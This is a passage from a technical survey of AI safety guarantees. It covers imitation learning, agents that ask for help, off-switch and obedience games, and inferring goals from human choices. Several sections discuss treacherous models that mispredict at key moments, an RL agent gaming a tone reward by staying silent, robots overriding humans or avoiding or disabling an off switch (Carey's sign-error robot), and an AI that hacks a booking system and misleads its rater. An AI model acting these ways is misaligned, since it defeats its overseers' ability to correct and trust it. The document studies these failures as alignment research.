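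Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and the discussion below it focused on how small *w* would be. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that it was probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a human demonstrator. He also described a case in which any safe learner needs a number of queries proportional to 1/*w*. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely models of the payments overseer, and on every request one model's output differs from all the others. The differing model is usually wrong, but on one request it is the true model, and the other models' outputs are all catastrophic. The learner cannot tell which request that is, so it has to keep asking. Cohen agreed and added that his proven bound was worse than 1/*w*.

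Cohen responded that real models would not take turns like this, because at least half of the wrong ones would fail on something as ordinary as the first paragraph of text they had to predict. The weight on the true model would therefore grow exponentially at first. The paper makes the same point about starting with a period of pure observation. Christiano replied that if safety depends on this argument, the argument needs a theorem.

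Both of them worried about *treacherous* models, which predict the human perfectly until an important moment and then deliberately mispredict. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched an algorithm for imitating deterministic humans. The number of queries it needs depends mainly on the total prior weight of treacherous models divided by the prior weight of the true model. Christiano accepted the sketch but thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean at least about 10³⁰ queries.

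Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole. For instance, a short program might generate a long description of a human and then run it. Neither side has a proof, and the practical value of a prior over all programs depends on who is right.

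### If the human is only approximately in the class

Cohen and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses of their results is that they require a class that contains the truth, an assumption they call infeasible in many realistic contexts. They leave approximate realizability outside the paper's scope, but conjecture that if the best approximation of the human in Π rarely causes certain bad events, then plausibly the imitator rarely causes them either.

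No proof of this conjecture appears to have been published as of December 2026. The existing proof does not carry over, because the inverse-posterior argument works only for the policy that actually generates the human's choices. An approximate model may lose weight with every query until it leaves the top set. (A later section describes what the imitator does when every model is wrong.)

The nearest result is from Goel and colleagues, whose learner stops or hands over when its validators disagree. With enough data, their bounds on how often it stops in training and on its regret in the test environment are both proportional to the square root of Δ, the per-episode misspecification level. Cutting Δ by a factor of 100 therefore improves the bounds only tenfold. The setting is also much narrower than the conjecture's. The human and all the models are deterministic, episodes are finite, total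 cost has an upper limit, and the learner needs recordings of the situations the expert meets in the test environment.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* allows the expert to lie outside the policy class but assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known class. Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which a learner that comes close to its training objective also earns nearly the best reward. In one of their two examples of misspecified classes, the learner cannot match the expert in a direction that has no effect on reward, and it earns 0.977. In the other, the mismatch affects reward, and the learner earns 0.5. This supports the intuition behind the conjecture that the kind of mismatch matters more than its size, but the results are about average reward, while the conjecture is about rare disasters.

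### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

For many AI systems, developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. They hope that staying close to this imitator will keep the system from doing anything the humans would not have done. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian learner whose model class includes the true human policy.

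Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training makes the divergence from the human to the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the agent to the imitator small, but neither limits the divergence from the agent to the human. Suppose the human never pays invoices with a changed account number, but the imitator has seen few such invoices and pays them 1% of the time. An agent that also pays them 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the human. An agent that always pays them has a divergence of only ln 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator.

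The main theorem shows that an agent can exploit such doubts indefinitely while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. Any model of the human can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to maximizing reward once something happens that has never happened before. Until then, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, so no data can count against it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered models together hold about a millionth of the imitator's credence. An agent that follows the instruction then has a total divergence of at most about 14 (20 times ln 2), however long it runs and whatever the humans would have done. This holds even if the true policy has more weight than any other model, because a Bayesian imitator averages over all its models, and the altered ones need only a small share of the average.

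More training data barely helps because the bound grows only with the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred. The paper proves that this complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its total divergence from the base model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. It used most of the allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence.

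A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The paper expresses doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, so the agent was probably further from humans than from the base model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that the agent can adopt simple behavior using little of its budget. It does not test the theorem, because Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian learner and, according to the paper, both the model and the training were too weak to show the full failure.

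Their remedy is to measure the divergence from the conservative imitator instead. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the conservative imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. An agent within a given divergence of this imitator is therefore at least as close to the human, and it cannot do anything the human would never do. The remedy still requires α to be well below *w*, and the agent must be able to ask for help, since sometimes no action will satisfy the limit. When the paper appeared, nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of the conservative imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis about the human.

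## Guarantees for agents that ask a human for help

The conservative imitator asks for help when its models of the human make different predictions, so it needs a Bayesian posterior over a vast class of policies. Another line of work avoids the posterior by using agents that ask when the current situation is unlike any in which a human has already advised them. The main results are in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues, ICML 2025) and its successor, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026). Both papers use the known-class premise.

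### Multiplying the chances of survival

In the ICML paper, the agent sees a situation x at each step and either chooses an action or queries the mentor and takes the action she would take. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

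Small risks at each step reduce the product of payoffs much more than the sum, which is what most learning theory uses. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 on each of 10,000 steps has 99.9% of the highest possible sum, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.005%. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average regret per step go to zero, whereas Plaut and colleagues require the total to go to zero as T, the length of the run the agent is built for, grows. This is possible even though risk accumulates, because an agent built for a longer run applies a stricter standard from the start.

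The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. One benefit is that the guarantee holds for every payoff function that meets the paper's assumptions.

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor is available, it may be better to avoid the application.

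### Local generalization

To act without asking, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. The assumption that permits this is *local generalization*. With πᵐ for the mentor's policy, there must be a constant L such that, for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

The left side compares the mentor's action for x with the action she would take in x′, both carried out in x. If the two situations are close, she may still choose different actions in them, but her action for one must be almost as safe in the other as the action she would take there.

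Whether the assumption is plausible depends on how the system encodes situations. Suppose the payments system describes an invoice only by its supplier and amount. A duplicate then looks the same as the original, and the agent will treat the overseer's approval of the original as advice to pay again. If the encoding also records whether the company has already paid, it can place the two invoices far apart. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a good encoding would have to place spots of 3 and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, but it must be able to measure how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its records.

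Local generalization thus adds an assumption about the human and one about the world. Some such assumption is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and the ICML paper proves that no agent can do this with few queries, even for some simple policy classes.

### Why a few questions are not enough in general

Local generalization is not sufficient either. The ICML paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be anything compatible with local generalization, every algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T has worst-case regret approaching one, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and the entire sequence of situations in advance.

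The proof uses situations drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1, which it divides into *f* equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky, and riskiest at the midpoint, where its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2*f*). Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so knowing which action is safe in one section gives the agent no information about the next, and it can only guess in a section where it has never asked for help.

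If there were as many sections as steps, each wrong guess would reduce the chance of survival so little that an agent with L = 1 that guessed wrong every time would still have about a 61% chance of surviving. If there were too few sections, the agent could ask once in each. The proof therefore uses a number in between, roughly the square root of T times the number of queries.

For example, if T is a trillion, L is 1 and the agent makes a million queries, there are a billion sections, and at least 99.9% of them never receive a query. The agent guesses wrong on about half of all steps, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over 5 × 10¹¹ wrong guesses, the risks add up to 125, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻¹²⁵.

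This mentor could follow any of 2*ᶠ* policies, one for each way of assigning safe actions to sections. This set of policies has VC dimension *f*, which grows without limit as T does. Restricting the mentor to a class of finite VC dimension rules out this construction, which is why the positive results need a policy class.

### From an ordinary learner to a safe agent

The JMLR paper builds its agent from an ordinary online learner, which predicts the mentor's action and then always sees the correct answer. Three reductions turn a guarantee for this learner into one for an agent in an irreversible world.

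1. *From constant to occasional feedback.* The agent queries at random with probability *k*/T per step, and the learner trains only on those steps. If the learner's regret over *k* steps is at most R(*k*), its regret over all T steps is at most (T/*k*) × R(*k*). With one query per 100 steps, each error the learner makes on a queried step stands for about 100 in total.
2. *From few errors to little danger.* The agent follows the learner's proposal only if a stored situation within distance ε of the current one led the mentor to take the proposed action. Otherwise it asks, does what she says and stores her answer. By local generalization, no unaided action adds more than Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of errors.
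3. *From little danger to high reward.* The agent now lives in a Markov decision process, a world where each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. Some states may be impossible to leave. The algorithm doesn't change. A small departure from the mentor slightly alters the probabilities of later states, which can cost reward on every remaining step, so regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the added risk.

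Suppose the learner in the payments office proposes to approve an invoice. The system looks in its store for a similar invoice that the overseer approved. A similar invoice that she refused does not count as support for approval.

Under the query rule, the agent may ask once for each of the learner's errors, in addition to the *k* random queries. It must also ask often enough to cover the space of situations, which takes a number of queries proportional to 1/εⁿ if situations have *n* dimensions.

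The paper sets *k* = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Ignoring logarithms and constants, the number of queries and the regret in reward both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero. The paper describes this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can do both in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets. Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, required a finite number of states.

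The rate gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions, *n*, increases. Over a trillion steps, the agent makes random queries on 1% of steps if *n* is two and on about 28% if *n* is ten. With ten dimensions, that share would take 10⁴⁴ steps to fall to 1%. An invoice described by its amount, date, supplier, account number and payment history could easily need more than ten dimensions.

### Where realizability enters

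The JMLR paper uses realizability in two places, and the first is in bounding the ordinary learner's regret R(*k*). Typical bounds are of order √*k*, which the paper calls "not good enough" for its last reduction to give the result it needs. Realizability gives much better bounds. With Littlestone dimension *d*, R(*k*) is at most *d*, however large *k* is. If an adversary can choose only a fairly spread-out distribution of situations, and not each exact situation, then with VC dimension *d* the regret is of order *d* log *k*, plus a term for how concentrated that distribution can be.

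The other use of the realizability assumption is in a single line of the proof of the danger bound. The bound depends on the learner's total errors, while regret is that total minus the errors of the best policy in the class. If the mentor's policy is in the class, the best policy makes no errors, so regret equals the learner's total errors. If every policy in the class differs from the mentor's on at least a fraction Δ of the T steps, the learner's total errors can exceed its regret by ΔT.

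An independent calculation using the paper's formulas shows the size of both effects. It assumes two-dimensional situations, a trillion steps and L = 1, and sets all unstated constants to one. The paper's settings then give *k* = 10¹⁰ random queries and a familiarity threshold ε of 0.0001.

| Case | Errors by the learner | Bound on total added risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentor in a class of Littlestone dimension *d* | 100*d* | 0.01*d* |
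| Mentor in a class of VC dimension *d* | about 2,800*d* | about 0.28*d* |
| Learner with regret √*k* | 10⁷ | 1,000 |
| Extra if the best policy differs from the mentor on a share Δ of steps | 10¹² × Δ | 10⁸ × Δ |

A bound on the chance of catastrophe is useful only if it is below one. Even with realizability, the VC bound is below one at this horizon only for classes of dimension three or less, and a class of dimension 100 would need more than 10²² steps. Without realizability, the √*k* term alone makes the bound useless. The Δ term does too, unless Δ is below 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 departures in a trillion decisions. If duplicate invoices make up 2% of requests and no policy in the class accounts for them, the Δ term is two million.

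The agent may also ask for help once for every error, so a fixed Δ adds up to ΔT queries and the rate of asking no longer goes to zero.

### Can better settings or a better learner repair it?

In one dimension, if the mentor herself is still in the class, changing *k* and ε can make the √*k* learner's bound on added risk shrink while queries grow more slowly than T. With *k* = T^0.9 and ε = T^−0.6, for example, the bound shrinks as T^−0.05. This fails in two dimensions. If the agent can make at most Q queries, then *k* is at most Q and ε is at least 1/√Q. The bound, εT/√*k*, is therefore at least T/Q, which is below one only if the agent may make more queries than there are steps. Additional dimensions make this worse.

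The designer also cannot expect to improve the √*k* rate in general. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) proves an upper bound of this form, up to a logarithm and a factor for the complexity of the class, and *Robust Online Learning* (2026) proves a matching lower bound up to a logarithm. However, the failure of one upper bound does not prove that a guarantee is impossible, and the ICML paper's older algorithm does better here than its successor. It uses a version of Hedge, which keeps a weight on each policy and reduces the weights of those that err. If N policies suffice to approximate the class and the agent queries with probability *p* per step, the regret against the best of them is at most 2 ln N / *p*², whether or not any policy is perfect. The lower bound does not apply to Hedge because, on the steps when it queries, it receives the answer before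 committing to a policy.

With the same dimensions and horizon, this algorithm makes random queries on about 6% of steps. For a class of small Littlestone dimension *d*, its added risk is at most about 0.23*d* + 1.6 × 10⁷ × Δ. This bound has no square-root term, so that term came from the choice of learner rather than the problem itself.

The Δ term is harder to remove. A smaller ε reduces the loss from each error, but the term falls below one only if ε is less than 1/(ΔT). With Δ at 0.1% and two dimensions, covering the space at that resolution takes about 10¹⁸ queries, a million times the number of steps.

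For any fixed Δ, the impossibility construction can be adapted to show that no algorithm solves the problem. The adapted version confines the independent sections to a share Δ of situations, and the mentor follows a policy from the class everywhere else. An agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T still never asks for help in most sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows. Because this argument concerns the limit of large T, it does not show how much misspecification an agent could tolerate over a particular horizon.

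Part of the guarantee still holds when the policy class is wrong, because the proof that an unaided action adds at most Lε to the risk uses local generalization and the stored answers, but not the policy class. The agent's remaining protection is then the distance measure. Suppose the encoding places duplicates far from other invoices. The learner follows the 1,000-dollar rule and proposes to pay a duplicate for 40 dollars. No approved duplicate is in the store, so the agent asks, and the overseer refuses. The learner makes the same proposal for every later duplicate, because no policy in its class can express her reason, so the agent never pays a duplicate but has to ask about each one. If instead the encoding places duplicates next to ordinary invoices, the agent pays them without asking.

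### Limits of the distance measure

Plaut and colleagues write that the JMLR algorithm is not ready for practical use and that its assumptions include a known policy class, full observation of the state and perfect measurement of distances. They compare perfect distance measurement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is an open problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common detectors have errors that cannot be eliminated. Many of them check whether an input produces unusual features inside a trained model, but an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary features if the model never learned to represent what is new about it.

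A guarantee can do without a mentor, but it then needs other assumptions. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either carries out an existing policy or abstains. They assume that abstaining is always safe, that the policy is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation. They prove that if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the mentors but uses a class of environment models. Its agent hands control to a mentor when its estimate of future value falls too low. Realizability then concerns the environment rather than the mentor's policy.

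### Experiments on when agents ask

An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how a detector can miss what matters. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that when the coin is moved, trained agents tend to run past it to the right-hand end. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let such an agent ask for help from a second agent trained with the coin moved. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

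Asking for help always beat not asking. But agents that asked when they were uncertain about their next action mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual images, did somewhat better. Asking at random with a fixed probability matched the image detector and clearly outperformed the uncertainty measures. The researchers suspect that random asking helped because it brought in the expert early in the level.

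To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. The system given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The system given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin. If so, a distance computed from those features would not distinguish a level with a misplaced coin from a familiar one.

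Later work found that this was not limited to one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three environments, asking at random again did surprisingly well, and simple measures of the agent's uncertainty significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments. In both studies the experts were programs and the agents did not learn from the answers, so the results are relevant to the familiarity test but not to realizability.

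Language models have a similar weakness. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could recover a fact by asking a simulated human the right question. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four leading models on the database tasks, solved about 91% with full information but under 40% when it had to decide what to ask. The GPT models rarely asked and tended to fill the gaps with assumptions. Training a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions improved both its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other. However, such training does not give an agent the exact distances that the theorems require.

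## Guarantees that infer goals from human choices

An agent that copies its overseer or follows her advice will rarely outperform her, and it has little guidance in situations where she has never made a decision. If it knew her goals, it could correct her mistakes and act sensibly in new situations. Several lines of research therefore try to infer a person's goals from her choices. Their guarantees assume that a known rule links her choices to some goal in a set Θ (the known-choice-rule premise).

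*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function, which assigns values to outcomes, from a record of behaviour. *Preference-based reward learning* infers one from comparisons, such as when a person picks the better of two chatbot answers. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot both work towards the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function.

All three need a link from goals to behaviour, and the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality. If Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with goal θ, she chooses a with probability

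P(a) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(b; θ)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes ever more likely to choose the best action. (Some papers define β the other way round, as a measure of noise.) With two options, only the difference in value matters, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

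If β is 1 and A is worth one unit more than B, she picks A about 73% of the time.

The model class can be wrong about the goals or about the link. Suppose Θ contains every way of weighing the size of a payment against the cost of paying late, but no goal that mentions duplicates. No weights will then explain why the overseer refuses a 40-dollar duplicate. An error in the link can exclude her too. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time must prefer A to C 94% of the time, because the odds multiply. If she prefers A to C only 80% of the time, no reward function describes her. (A later section covers experiments on how people actually choose.)

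### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the switch. It tries to maximise the human's reward but is unsure what the action is worth to her. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, proposing the action is never worse on average than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

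People make mistakes, however, so the robot's choice depends on its estimate of how often they err. Suppose the payments system handles an unusual kind of invoice. Paying is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise, and not paying is worth zero. The overseer misjudges an invoice with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. Paying at once yields 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, while deferring yields 0.9(1 − *e*) − 0.2*e* = 0.9 − 1.1*e*. The system therefore defers only if its estimate of *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

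| Believed *e* | True *e* | System's choice | Average value | Share of invoices that are bad and get paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Defers | 0.845 | 0.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | Pays at once | 0.700 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | Defers | 0.570 | 3% |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | Pays at once | 0.700 | 10% |

In the second row, the system overrides a person who is right 95% of the time, and its only mistake is the value of *e*. Overestimating her error rate makes bad payments 20 times as common, while underestimating it loses some value but still prevents most of them. A designer who is unsure about *e* and worries mainly about bad payments should therefore assume the human is careful. The last row shows that even a correct model can lead the system to override her, because the game rewards average value and not obedience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give the example of a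 self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The system tolerates less human error as its confidence grows. If it is 99% sure that paying is good, it defers only when *e* is below about 2%. If it is completely sure, it defers only to someone who never errs. An incomplete set of goals can make the system falsely certain. If no goal in Θ makes paying a duplicate bad, the system will be certain that it should pay and will treat every refusal as a mistake.

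A single error rate also doesn't show how errors are split between good and bad invoices. An overseer who approves everything unread is wrong about only 10% of these invoices, but deferring to her yields 0.7, the same as paying at once. A system that assumed a 10% error rate on both good and bad invoices would calculate 0.79. A Boltzmann-rational overseer errs less when more is at stake. Deferring to her would be worthwhile until she refused 21% of good invoices and approved 6% of bad ones.

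For a Boltzmann-rational human and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

benefit of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

Here S is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision carries information, and the second is what it would lose if the switch were triggered by chance instead of by a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the normal and Boltzmann assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game without them, for any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics. This removes the restriction on the form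 of the beliefs, but the robot can still override a reliable person if its beliefs about her are wrong.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

### Obedience when the model is wrong

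*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that has to learn a human's goal from her orders. At each step, the robot receives an order and may follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot infers the weights from past orders.

If its model is correct, the ideal Bayesian robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if the human is not perfectly rational. The proof that it eventually gains as much as possible requires the prior to give the true weights non-zero mass, which is again a realizability assumption.

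A robot with too few features can disobey even a sensible order. Suppose the payments system can pay an invoice in full, pay half or pay nothing, and its only feature is the amount paid. The best action is then to pay everything or nothing, depending on the sign of that feature's weight. If the overseer orders it to pay half while she checks the rest, no weight makes her order the single best action, so the system has no reason to follow it.

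In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of the features obeyed too little and could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned to outperform a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features.

A wrong value of β can be harmless because the likelihood of a series of orders depends only on β multiplied by the weights. A robot that doubles β and picks the best-fitting weights will halve every weight and still rank the actions in the same order. The error can still matter for the ideal Bayesian robot, whose prior favours weights of a particular size, and in the off-switch game, where the robot has to compare its own confidence with the human's reliability.

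Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model can explain a single order. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such safeguards catch only some errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) Suppose the robot treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse one when told to do either. The human keeps ordering the better one. The robot's model predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the test and keeps performing the worse action forever. If the better action is shutting down, the robot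 will never shut down.

Carey's main example is a sign error in the reward function. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming mistake gives the robot the formula 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order from the human can change its choice. In half of these cases the true value is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average over all games. Even if every other game yielded the maximum of 2, the overall average would be −0.6.

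Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot is certain that continuing is better. The theorems about deferring assume that the robot has the correct posterior over the human's goal, so they do not apply. If designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But a robot that can avoid situations where the switch works has a reason to do so. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for exactly what it would lose works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off.

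Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a correct prior and reward function. This still requires the robot to have no incentive to remove the module, which Carey thinks is feasible within the same framework. Carey's disagreement with "The Off-Switch Game" is thus mostly about what safety should depend on. Milli and colleagues had already written that a robot's model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong and that designs should lean towards obedience for now.

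Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, who both worked on the off-switch paper, have since described limits of this approach. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) defends uncertainty about goals as a route to alignment, but shows that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences can keep making mistakes indefinitely. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) says that uncertainty about the reward helps when the data leave a question open, for example when people have liked a few emojis and nobody knows whether they want many, but not when the feedback is biased. In one example, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the AI system hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Because people rate what they saw,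 a learner that assumes they rate what happened will become more confident in the wrong goal with every such rating.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

The natural response to a wrong link between goals and choices is to learn the link as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all her biases. An observer who knows her policy π perfectly can conclude only that p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces π whatever the reward.

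Suppose the payments overseer refuses duplicates and sums above 1,000 dollars, and approves everything else. At least four explanations fit every decision she will ever make:

| Her goal | Her planner | A robot that adopts the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid fraud and waste | Sensible, with some biases | Helps her, and corrects her mistakes |
| None | Produces these decisions whatever she wants | Has no reason to prefer any action |
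| To make exactly these decisions | Always does what she wants most | Imitates her |
| Maximise fraud and waste | The sensible planner, applied to the opposite of her goal | Works against her |

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanations in the second and third rows need only the policy and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the simplest possible. The explanation in the last row is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is almost the same length.

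These results require a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. In an artificial enough language, the sensible explanation could be the shortest, but that offers little reassurance. If negation takes ten bits, the opposite goal has at least about a thousandth of the true goal's prior weight, and no amount of data changes that ratio, because the two goals make identical predictions. The same bound holds with the two goals swapped, so the opposite goal could be more probable than the true one.

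They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is substantially more complex than the simplest ones. Their argument is that her policy does not determine which of her choices are mistakes. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and even one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions, so recording a particular set of judgements takes information beyond the policy. The conjecture is plausible, but the practical problem doesn't depend on it, because a prior that merely failed to favour the true goal over its opposite would be enough to cause it.

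Realizability does not help here, because the learner will never identify the true pair of planner and reward, even if the class contains that pair and the prior gives it substantial weight. A cautious learner that keeps every plausible goal and avoids any action that is bad under one of them will be unable to act, because any action that is good under the true goal is bad under the opposite goal.

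The argument also applies to asking the overseer what she wants, because her answers are part of her behaviour and the learner has to assume something about how they relate to her goals. Evidence about how her brain produces a choice might help, since the theorems consider only her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people manage to judge one another's goals because they share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Observation cannot supply these beliefs. Even the weak assumption that people get what they want more often than chance lets the learner discard the last row of the table. It does not rule out the third row, where the overseer is perfectly rational.

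Goals can also remain ambiguous when the assumed link between goals and choices is correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is optimal under two goals, a robot that sees a person choose it can remain uncertain about her goal, no matter how rational she is. Suppose one goal makes approving an invoice the only best action, while the other makes approving it and holding it for a week equally good. If the robot starts with even odds, seeing her approve the invoice raises its credence in the first goal to at most 2/3. If approval is the only best action under both goals, seeing it does not change the odds.

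A person who knows that the robot is learning could choose more informative actions. Hadfield-Menell finds that this kind of teaching can be much more efficient than passive observation. But it requires a more elaborate assumption about how her choices relate to her goals, because the robot needs a correct model of how she teaches. In one setting Hadfield-Menell studies, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes her message differently from how she encoded it.

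### How much damage a small error in the link can do

Inferring goals from human choices requires assuming a link between the two, and no assumed link will be exact. A guarantee therefore needs small errors in the link to cause only small errors in the inferred goal. Two papers examine whether this holds and reach conclusions that appear to conflict.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a negative result for settings with continuous actions. For any assumed human model, data set and tolerance, there is a human whose behaviour is within that tolerance of the model in KL divergence, but whose goal the learner infers with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

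In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The true person has θ near 0 but enormously overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's prediction. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1.

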